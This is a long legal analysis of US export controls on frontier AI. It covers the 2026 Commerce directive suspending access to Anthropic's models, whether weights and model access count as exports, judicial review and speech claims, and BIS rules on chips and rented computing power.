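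On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Until further notice, the letter required the company to get an individual licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes these terms, which expressly included deemed exports and reexports. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

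Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although Americans could lawfully have kept using them. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the flaws the model had found were minor and other public models could find them too. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) quotes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated a grave weakness, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.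 Anthropic later reported that in its own tests, less capable models from several companies reproduced the findings. Those tests are the best public evidence on the point, but they come from an interested party, and the government has not published its own assessment.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, exempted organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, who until then could not lawfully use the model they were supposed to repair. The requirement still applied to everyone else, and it still applied in full to Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported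 that it was unclear what Anthropic had had to do to obtain the exemptions.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three undertakings that Lutnick gave as the reason:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before others find them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
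- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a longer list of its own, promising government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments but, as Spencer Fane pointed out, set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

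### Weights, models and the definition of technology

ECRA gives the Commerce Department power over commodities, software and technology. The statute's definition of technology includes information, "in tangible or intangible form", necessary to develop, produce or use another item (quoted in an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq).

Weights fit the statute's definition of technology fairly well. The code that runs a large model does nothing useful without them, so they are information necessary for using software. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export control. BIS likewise gave weights a technology entry in the January 2025 rule.

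A reasonable objection is that weights belong under software because they are closer to a compiled program. An engineer can learn to make something from a blueprint or a process manual, but learns almost nothing from reading a terabyte of weights.

Whether weights are software or technology matters little for transfers abroad, because ECRA covers both. The Commerce Department could control a copy of the weights sent from San Francisco to São Paulo in either case. The classification matters much more for foreign staff in the United States, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code. If weights count as object code, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco can work on them without a licence.

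The term "model" is less precise than "weights". In his letter, Lutnick imposed the requirement on the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" without specifying whether he meant the weights, the code, the running service or all of them. Mayer Brown noted that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that Lutnick did not identify the item that these models were supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but its drafters cannot have had chatbots in mind then.

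The department could answer that a control on the whole model includes its weights. That would be enough if Anthropic had planned to ship the weights abroad, but it had no such plan, and nearly everyone the letter affected was using the models through Anthropic's service.

### Whether access is an export

A user in Lisbon who queries Fable 5 receives an answer from the United States but not the model itself, and the licence requirement was for the model.

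BIS had addressed similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions. In 2009 it advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The 2011 opinion covered foreign technicians who maintain a cloud provider's systems, and the 2014 opinion covered software that customers use online without downloading it. Mayer Brown reads all three to mean that remote access is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

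An advisory opinion interprets the rules for one set of facts, and BIS can change its interpretation, as it did in November 2026 for some rented chips. But the definitions in the EAR support the same conclusion as the opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that someone who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. A release has to reveal the technology, and Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

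| What the foreign person gets | Is it an export on BIS's earlier approach? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights, sent abroad | Yes |
| A chance to work on the weights inside a US laboratory | Yes, if weights are technology |
| An answer that contains controlled technical information | Probably, for that answer |
| An ordinary answer, such as a translation | No |
| An account that the person has not used | No |

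A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill does not prove that BIS lacks the power, although opponents of the directive treat it as proof. Legislators sometimes vote to remove doubt about the law as well as to fill a gap in it, and courts give little weight to bills that have not passed. BIS's own conduct is better evidence, because according to WilmerHale the bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently assuming that it needed a change in the statute to control remote access.

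### The emerging-technology power

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR.

Section 4817 covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Congress told the executive branch to identify them through an interagency process with public notice and comment, and told the Commerce Department to control the technologies identified. Subsection (b)(1) allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required. Lutnick's letter took that form. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the department had never used this power before. That can only be true of interim controls on a single company, since BIS had already published general rules under the section, including one in 2022 on software for designing advanced chips.

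The weak point is the identification of the technology. In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI and machine learning, but a request for comments does not identify a technology. The term "machine learning" is also broad enough to cover an email spam filter.

Four members of the House, two from each party, raised the problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires and, if not, on what authority it had skipped that process. They also asked whether it had measured other companies' models against the same standard.

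Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because letters of this kind follow a different process from licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony explains why the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off on the letter, but not how the two models came to count as identified technologies under section 4817, which is a separate requirement.

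Section 4817 also contains an exception. The department may not use the section to control anything that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, protects from regulation, and IEEPA protects "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Harvard Law Review describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack, which is correct for the regulations in general but overlooks the exception in section 4817. A model's answers are arguably informational materials, but it is much harder to say the same of its weights because they do not inform anyone.

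### The military-intelligence power

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR, if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will get hold of it. The item need not be on the control list, and BIS does not have to consult the public first. Taken alone, this was the safer of Lutnick's two grounds.

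These notices are called "is informed" letters, and BIS uses them regularly. They typically name a product and a destination or set of buyers. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions letters to Nvidia in 2025 about selling certain products to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing novel in the method but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

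Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. That concern does not easily justify requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world. But the government can reasonably argue that a licence requirement confined to Russia would stop very little, because a Russian officer could open an account in Portugal under a false name, and a provider that cannot verify nationality would not notice.

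That argument justifies some precautions outside the listed countries, but it does not explain why the letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later, which suggests that the first letter was broader than the risk required.

Neither ground settles whether the statute allows control of access to models. Sections 4817 and 744.22(b) both apply to exports, reexports and transfers, so if using a model is none of these, the department had nothing to license for most of Anthropic's customers.

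### The government's best reply

The department has never published a full legal defence of the letter. Its strongest available defence rests on what the user receives rather than on the model itself. Rozenshtein points out that if technology means information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, some of a model's answers may qualify. The control list already covers certain technology for developing intrusion software, which attackers use to break into computers. If a model sends such information to a user abroad, technology has left the country, just as it would if an American engineer had emailed it.

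The department can then argue that it had to control access to the model because it could not control individual answers. Nobody can list in advance what a model will write. If the model's safeguards are unreliable and its provider can't tell who is asking, blocking all foreign users is the only sure way to keep controlled answers from those not allowed to receive them.

Harvard Law Review responds that the letter targeted the models and did not mention their answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. An answer the model has not yet written is also at most potential access, which BIS itself says is not a release.

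The department could also argue that large-scale access might slowly transfer the technology through distillation, since a foreign laboratory that trains its own model on enough of another model's answers can reproduce part of that model's ability without obtaining its weights. The January 2025 rule's treatment of teacher and student models rested on similar reasoning. Harvard Law Review counters that BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a release, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. Even if the department's argument holds, it supports restricting customers who send enormous numbers of questions much better than it supports cutting off someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

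ECRA says what exporting "includes", so the term may cover other things too, and a court might accept that Congress meant it to cover new technology. The government could then fairly easily defend an order to block answers with controlled technical content for users in China and Russia. But Lutnick's letter covered everything two general-purpose models could do, for most of the world's population, and on the public record its legal authority over ordinary access was weak.

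### Legion's suit

The only case to challenge the directive came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is an American company, but Business Standard reported that its developers include Canadians working from Canada. They used Fable 5 to build the company's product and lost access to the model overnight. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

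According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the directive went beyond ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. It asked the court to set the directive aside and to block its enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party. In response to questions, it said it was grateful to the administration for working towards a solution, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

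The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. No court had ruled on the claims, so the case sets no precedent.

### How far courts can review export decisions

Legion would have had a hard time even with good arguments. Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from most of the APA, including its rules on public notice and comment and on judicial review. In an ordinary APA case, a court can set aside a decision because the agency ignored evidence, failed to explain itself or changed its policy without a good reason. Those grounds are normally unavailable against an export control, so a company that relied on BIS's cloud opinions for years can't ask a court to strike down a control just because BIS abandoned those opinions without explanation.

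Courts can still hear a claim that an agency has acted entirely outside its powers, but such a claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, arguing that ECRA did not allow BIS to list a company over human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, held that the company could not sue under the APA. The company therefore had to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just offer a better reading of an unclear provision, and it could not.

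This test makes some of the objections to the directive much weaker. A court could easily find the statute unclear because its definition of export uses the word "includes". Legion's best chance was probably section 4817, because a duty to identify a technology before controlling it looks like the kind of clear limit the court had in mind. But the government could still have relied on section 744.22(b), which doesn't require it to identify the technology first.

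A company could also get into court by breaking the order and disputing it when the government prosecutes. The judge would then have to decide whether an export had taken place, and would have to read a criminal statute with some care. However, wilful violations of ECRA carry up to 20 years in prison, and few executives will take that risk.

Companies can also bring constitutional claims, since Congress did not clearly bar courts from hearing them. Anthropic could have brought one over the export directive. It was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge in that case found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. To win a similar case over the directive, Anthropic would have had to prove that officials acted to punish it, and they could have cited the jailbreak report as another reason.

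### Weights as speech

The First Amendment is the other constitutional limit. The closest cases are two about encryption from around 2000, when the EAR required a licence to post encryption source code on the internet.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a panel of a federal appeals court held in 1999 that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas. It found the export licence requirement an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in the meantime and the larger group never ruled. The panel's decision is therefore not binding, though it remains influential.

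Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post similar programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. But it added that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest and burdens no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test.

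Both courts protected source code because people read it, but nobody reads weights. A training process sets them automatically, and even their developers struggle to say what any one of them does. In this they resemble object code, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether object code is protected. Anyone defending weights as speech therefore has to rely on how researchers use them. Scientists publish weights so that others can study, test and change them, and a licence requirement would stop that exchange much as one stopped Bernstein from publishing his source code.

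This argument is strongest for published weights, which BIS left outside the January 2025 rule. A company that sends closed weights to one customer under a confidentiality agreement isn't taking part in a public discussion. A court would probably accept a control on that transfer under the test in *Junger* if the government could identify a real security interest. The directive was more vulnerable to this argument, because a model's answers are in plain language and Americans have a recognised right to receive information, including from abroad.

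First Amendment challenges help foreign developers least. In a 2020 case about funding for foreign health organisations, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The Japanese company in Osaka therefore could not have relied on *Bernstein* to challenge the January 2025 rule. It would have needed an American to sue, such as a researcher in Boston who wanted its weights.

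### An American company with foreign users

The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic, much of its property and the people the government could prosecute are in San Francisco. Users abroad lost access to both models, although they received no order. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

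Other American developers acted on the implied warning. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. Cooperation was officially voluntary, and President Trump had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models in an executive order of 2 June. But Kessler told the House in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

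Foreign developers have much less reason to worry about those tools. Anthropic says other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The department's letter to Anthropic did not restrict Kimi, so a customer who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to it the same evening.

BIS can use section 744.22(b) only for items subject to the EAR. Without section 734.9(l), weights that the company in Osaka trained and keeps in Japan usually aren't subject to the EAR, so if the department sent the company the same kind of letter about them, it would have no legal force.

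That changes if the company brings a copy to the United States. Many foreign developers rent American servers to give American customers faster answers, and a copy stored in Oregon is subject to the EAR. The department could forbid the company to send that copy to Brazil without a licence, but the company could send the original from Osaka instead.

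## Whether control of chips and rented computing reaches training itself

BIS gave up its claim over weights trained in Osaka, but the chips that trained them are still subject to the EAR. The United States can therefore use chip controls to reach foreign training, in principle more directly than through controls on weights. A control on weights takes effect only once a model exists, while preventing a developer from buying or renting the chips stops it from training the model at all. BIS has pursued this approach since May 2025, first through a policy statement and then through rules on chip sales to China and on rented computing power.

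### Training for weapons and military intelligence

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced the end of the January 2025 rule, BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned companies that they may need a licence if they know that a model is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military intelligence in China or another restricted country. The warning covered anyone who supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider for such training, providers that use chips they already own for it, and US persons who support it in other ways, such as by working on it under contract.

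BIS was applying its existing catch-all controls here, which depend on what an item or service is for and so have no minimum number of chips or operations. An American engineer who knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme train a small model for designing nerve agents would have risked violating them, even if the model ran on a single server.

A model's purpose is often unsettled when training begins. A general-purpose model trained to predict text can later summarise contracts for a bank or intercepted messages for a spy agency. A Malaysian data centre that rents 10,000 chips to a Chinese chatbot company can't know about a military contract the company will sign two years later. So although the policy statement applied to training itself, it covered only the few training runs whose military purpose somebody already knew.

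### H200s for China

BIS then loosened the controls in January 2026 by introducing case-by-case review for chip exports to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 units of processing performance and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies with a score of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies at 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 does not, because it scores about 36,000.

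An applicant has to show that US supply is sufficient, that production for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users, and that shipments of the product to China will be at most half the volume shipped to users in the United States. The Chinese recipient must have adequate security procedures and screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

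This laboratory tests chips to confirm that they perform as their maker claims and so stay under the limits, but nobody tests the models. A Chinese developer with 30,000 H200s could reach 10^26 operations in a little over three months, and none of the conditions would require it to tell BIS what it was training or whether the result was dangerous. BIS could refuse the chips or write further conditions into an individual licence, but the published conditions concern American supply, the chip's speed and who gets to use it.

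### Renting in place of buying

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them, and many did so in data centres elsewhere in Asia. BIS wrote section 744.24 of the November 2026 rule to restrict this. National Law Review (2026) describes the section as a new area of regulation, because earlier chip controls had focused on physical shipments.

Legally, section 744.24 still applies to a transaction in chips. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to or for restricted-country companies. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a friendly one. No licence exception applies unless BIS provides one, and BIS reviews applications case by case. By attaching the requirement to the hardware,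 BIS avoided claiming outright that renting out a computer is an export, although lawyers doubt that ECRA supports every part of the rule.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips that restricted-country companies can access. According to the National Law Review, a data centre passes it with 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fill 95 ordinary servers, or with four racks of the newer GB300 system. The 95 servers draw roughly one megawatt in total. BIS had told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

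It is not entirely clear whose access counts towards the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the amount a single restricted-country company receives, while WilmerHale describes it as the total all such companies receive. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, they exceed the threshold only on WilmerHale's reading. BIS wrote the threshold as an aggregate, so a cautious operator would add the start-ups' chips together.

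### What 12 million units can train

For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 12 million units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. That is the output of about 750 H100 chips, each of which can do roughly 10^15 operations a second.

At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second, so it would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years, to reach 10^26 operations. With 8-bit arithmetic, which the same chips perform twice as fast, it would still take more than five years.

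In 90 days the cluster could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a model with 20 billion weights on 19 trillion tokens. The model would be useful, but its training compute would be only about a fortieth of the 10^26 operations specified in 4E091 and the state safety statutes. To reach 10^26 in the same 90 days, a company would have to rent a cluster about 43 times the threshold size, or some 32,000 H100s.

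BIS has therefore set the threshold far below what frontier training requires. Any company from a restricted country that rents enough chips abroad to train a 10^26 model in a reasonable time will exceed it many times over, unless it spreads the work across data centres that are not counted together. Many companies with no plans to train such a model will also exceed it, such as a Chinese bank that rents 1,000 H100s only to run a customer-service model. BIS intended this, since its stated aim covers running advanced models as well as training them.

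The threshold also measures capacity at a given time, whereas 4E091 measured accumulated work. A customer can run 700 H100s for a decade without reaching 12 million units, while one that rents 1,000 exceeds the threshold from the first day.

### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Otherwise, a customer could stay below the threshold by renting 500 chips in each of two buildings. The link can be digital, so the sites need not be adjacent or even in the same country.

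This works well against an operator that divides one customer's work among its own sites, but less well if the customer divides the work among different operators. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 700 H100s from each of three competing companies in Johor, Osaka and Frankfurt, and writes its own software to train one model on all of them. The three sites may then be working as a unit, but each operator sees only its own third. Training over ordinary long-distance connections is slower and harder to organise, which limits how many sites a customer can combine. At 700 chips a site, a 10^26-operation run completed within 90 days would need about 46 unrelated providers.

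### Training on behalf of someone else

BIS came closest to regulating training as such in its explanation of the phrase "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight, BIS states in the preamble that the phrase covers not only a restricted-country company that logs in under its own name, but also a customer from any other country who trains or helps to train a model for such a company, or provides models to it.

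For example, a Singaporean laboratory might rent 5,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. BIS reads the rule as requiring a supplier that knows about the arrangement to get a licence before shipping the chips, even though the carmaker never uses the machines itself. In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), Jones Day likewise reads the rule as covering remote access used to train or supply models for these companies.

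The wording on providing models restores a little of the control BIS gave up when it removed 4E091. If the Singaporean laboratory trains a model for its own purposes and later gives the Chinese carmaker a copy, no control on weights now applies. But because the laboratory is providing a model to a restricted-country company, its access to rented chips may need a licence. BIS would be using access to chips to influence where the model goes, the reverse of its method in January 2025, when control of chips gave it jurisdiction over the weights.

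How far this extends is uncertain. A developer that publishes its weights provides them to every company in China, among others. The exclusion for published technology covers the weights but not the chips, which section 744.24 controls. BIS has not said that an open-weight developer needs a licence whenever it rents a large cluster abroad, and it is hard to believe that BIS meant to require one. It is also unclear how the reading applies to a developer with its own data centre, like the company in Osaka, which has no provider to ask it questions. A court might also give BIS's explanation less weight than the text of the regulation, because the explanation is in the preamble.

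### A second test, for the main user

BIS applied a different test under section 744.23(a)(3), the October 2023 control that it now says always covered some rented chips. The two tests can produce opposite results for the same data centre. Under section 744.23(a)(3), a data centre's chips are "for" a restricted-country company if the company buys them, directly or indirectly, or uses more than half of the centre's total computing power.

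The cases below assume that all the chips are H100s subject to the EAR, and that the supplier knows the facts.

| Arrangement | More than 12 million units? (744.24) | More than half the computing power? (744.23) |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company uses 400 of the 600 chips in a small data centre in Thailand | No, 6.3 million | Yes |
| A Chinese company uses 2,000 of 20,000 chips in Norway | Yes, 31.7 million | No |
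| A Chinese company uses 500 of 5,000 chips at each of two linked sites in Japan | Yes, 15.8 million | No |
| A French company uses 2,000 of 20,000 chips in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes, on BIS's reading of "for an entity" | No |
| A Chinese company uses 2,000 of 20,000 chips in Virginia | No, the chips have not left the United States | No, for the same reason |

The Norwegian cases matter in practice because a data-centre operator that followed Nvidia's recent advice would pass the test in section 744.23 but could still be far above the threshold in section 744.24. Nvidia told operators in November 2026 that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

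The National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre, as in the Virginia case, have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not apply to them. A Chinese company could rent enough chips there to train a model using 10^26 operations, and now that 4E091 is gone, no entry written for model weights would stop it from sending the result home. The catch-all controls would still apply if somebody knew of a military or weapons purpose. BIS may prefer such training to happen in the United States, where it can more easily find out about it, but the gap is hard to reconcile with its aim of keeping these companies from training advanced models on American chips.

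### When a data centre will not answer

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the subject. In a note to section 744.24, BIS also told suppliers that they must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them.

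If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier can still ship if it first resolves the doubt, perhaps by getting the information elsewhere. Otherwise it needs a licence. This reverses the usual position, in which a seller who has found nothing wrong may ship.

Control of a company depends on more than where it is headquartered. A start-up with its head office and parent company in Singapore is not a restricted-country company on paper, but its founders and main investors may live in Shenzhen. BIS wants suppliers to look into such cases so that companies can't escape the rule by restructuring. But having an investor there does not by itself make the start-up a restricted-country company, so the supplier may have to ask for information that does not settle whether the supplier needs a licence.

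Several companies can stand between a chip maker and the person who trains the model. A server manufacturer may sell to a data centre that leases to a cloud company, which rents to a laboratory with a Chinese client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warned that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information they now need. The note mentions no requirement to record how many operations a customer performs, so a supplier can comply without knowing how large a model the customer is training.

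### Chips already in place

The control continues after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts providing computing power above the threshold to companies from restricted countries, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, is responsible, even if they had no part in importing the chips. Since the effective date, suppliers that ship without a licence have had to warn their customers about this.

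Suppose the Japanese company in Osaka finishes training its own model and rents 1,000 of its 30,000 chips to a Chinese robotics company. Each chip scores about 16,000 units, so the rental would give the robotics company access to about 16 million. The Japanese company would therefore need permission from Washington before the rental begins, even though it designed the chips itself and they don't move.

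Foreign-made products that contain the chips do not get the usual exemption for goods below a minimum share of American content. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because BIS looks through the finished server to the covered chip inside.

### Ninety days for existing customers

Many data centres already had Chinese customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule. These data centres must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. Under an executive order, US agencies may take up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary application, so an operator that does not apply until the end of December could miss the deadline.

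WilmerHale noted that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator that keeps serving the same customers has not exported anything or changed how its chips are used. This may be why BIS threatened future restrictions, since it can more easily refuse an operator new chips than punish it for continuing to run the ones it has.

The 90 days also do not clearly help a data centre whose main user is Chinese. BIS says that chips for such a centre already needed a licence under the 2023 control. The operator would therefore have to apply for permission to continue an arrangement that BIS believes began unlawfully. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of these past arrangements contestable.

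### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power that customers use only for "commercial recommender systems". These systems, such as the software that picks the next video in a social media app, rank or suggest products, services or content based on users' behaviour. Anyone relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS.

A Chinese video company can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to recommend clips to its viewers. It loses the exemption if it also uses them to train a chatbot, because both the design and the use must be exclusively for recommendations. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), systems that incorporate generative models do not qualify. Ordinary shopping apps may therefore lose the exemption as their developers add AI-written summaries and assistants.

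This exemption is the only part of section 744.24 that depends on what the software does. BIS reasoned that ranking products and posts does not pose the same threat to national security. It made no similar distinction among generative models, so the section treats a small translation model and a powerful model for finding software flaws alike if they need the same number of chips.

### Buying chips through other countries, or designing them

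Besides renting, a company could get around the direct ban by having chips diverted through a third country, or by designing its own and ordering them from a foreign foundry. The November 2026 rule tightened controls on both. To limit diversion, BIS added the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers that use the requirement's exemption for American recipients in those countries must report to BIS each month what they shipped, how many units, and to whom.

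When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much its government helps enforce US controls. Under these criteria, a government can improve its companies' chances by policing smugglers, but not by making its AI developers test their models.

If an advanced chip's designer is in an affected country or has its ultimate parent there, BIS no longer lets foundries use two of the ways to show that the chip is not a controlled data-centre chip. This matters for training because a company that can order its own powerful chips from Taiwan does not need to rent anyone else's.

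### Control before training, but only for some customers

Section 744.24 takes effect at a much better moment than the dropped control on weights, because it can block training before a model is finished. Under 4E091, a Chinese laboratory could have finished a model and published it. Under section 744.24, if BIS refuses a licence for 30,000 chips in a foreign data centre that serves the laboratory, the laboratory can't begin its training run there. If the laboratory is a new customer at a data centre that already has its chips, the operator has to apply for a licence before giving it access above the threshold. The requirement also covers changes of use, so it can take effect halfway through a run if the customer takes on a Chinese client.

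But the control depends on who the customer is, or who the customer works for. It therefore leaves out much of the training done by the four laboratories compared earlier, each of which has a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The London and Paris laboratories can train as much as they like, on their own chips or rented ones, as long as no company from a restricted country is involved. Neither has to test its model, report an accident or tell BIS that the model exists. The Chinese laboratory falls outside the section because it used Huawei chips at home and rented nothing, though it would need a licence to use a large cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

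Holland & Knight note that advanced chips bound for the United Arab Emirates need a licence, except in transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. If the Emirati laboratory is not one of those entities, BIS can decide whether it gets the chips for its next model, and could attach conditions. Once the laboratory has the chips, section 744.24 does not restrict it from training a model for itself, however large or dangerous the model is.

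BIS could change this without reviving controls on model weights. It still has jurisdiction over most of the hardware that foreign developers use, and the January 2025 rule set a precedent by attaching training bans to some chip exports. A future rule could require every buyer of a very large cluster to declare its biggest training runs, or to test the resulting models, as a condition of supply. Such a rule would face the objection that ECRA concerns military potential and foreign policy, and it would revive complaints from allies who disliked restrictions on how they used chips they had bought.

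## Whether the rules can be enforced against developers abroad

If BIS made foreign buyers of large clusters declare their training runs, it would still need a way to detect and punish false declarations. Its officials cannot search a data centre in Abu Dhabi without the Emirati government's consent. Enforcement abroad therefore depends largely on what a company owns in the United States or still needs from it.

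### What BIS can do to a foreign company

| Measure | What it involves | When it hurts a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | For each violation, up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | It has assets or business in the United States |
| Criminal prosecution | Prison and fines for wilful violations | Its staff travel to the United States or to a country that will extradite them |
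| Denial of export privileges | A ban on dealing in items subject to the EAR, which also binds its suppliers | It needs American chips, software or spare parts |
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send it items subject to the EAR | Same |
| Refusal of a chip licence | The developer can't lawfully get the chips it has ordered | It wants to train a larger model than its present chips allow |

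A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026).

Fines are awkward to apply to weights because the maximum depends on the value of the transaction. If the Japanese company in Osaka had sold its model to a Brazilian customer for $40 million without the licence that the January 2025 rule required, BIS could have fined it up to $80 million. If it had copied the model to its own servers in Brazil, there would have been no price. BIS would have had to estimate the copy's value or settle for the fixed sum, which is very small for a company that can afford 30,000 advanced chips.

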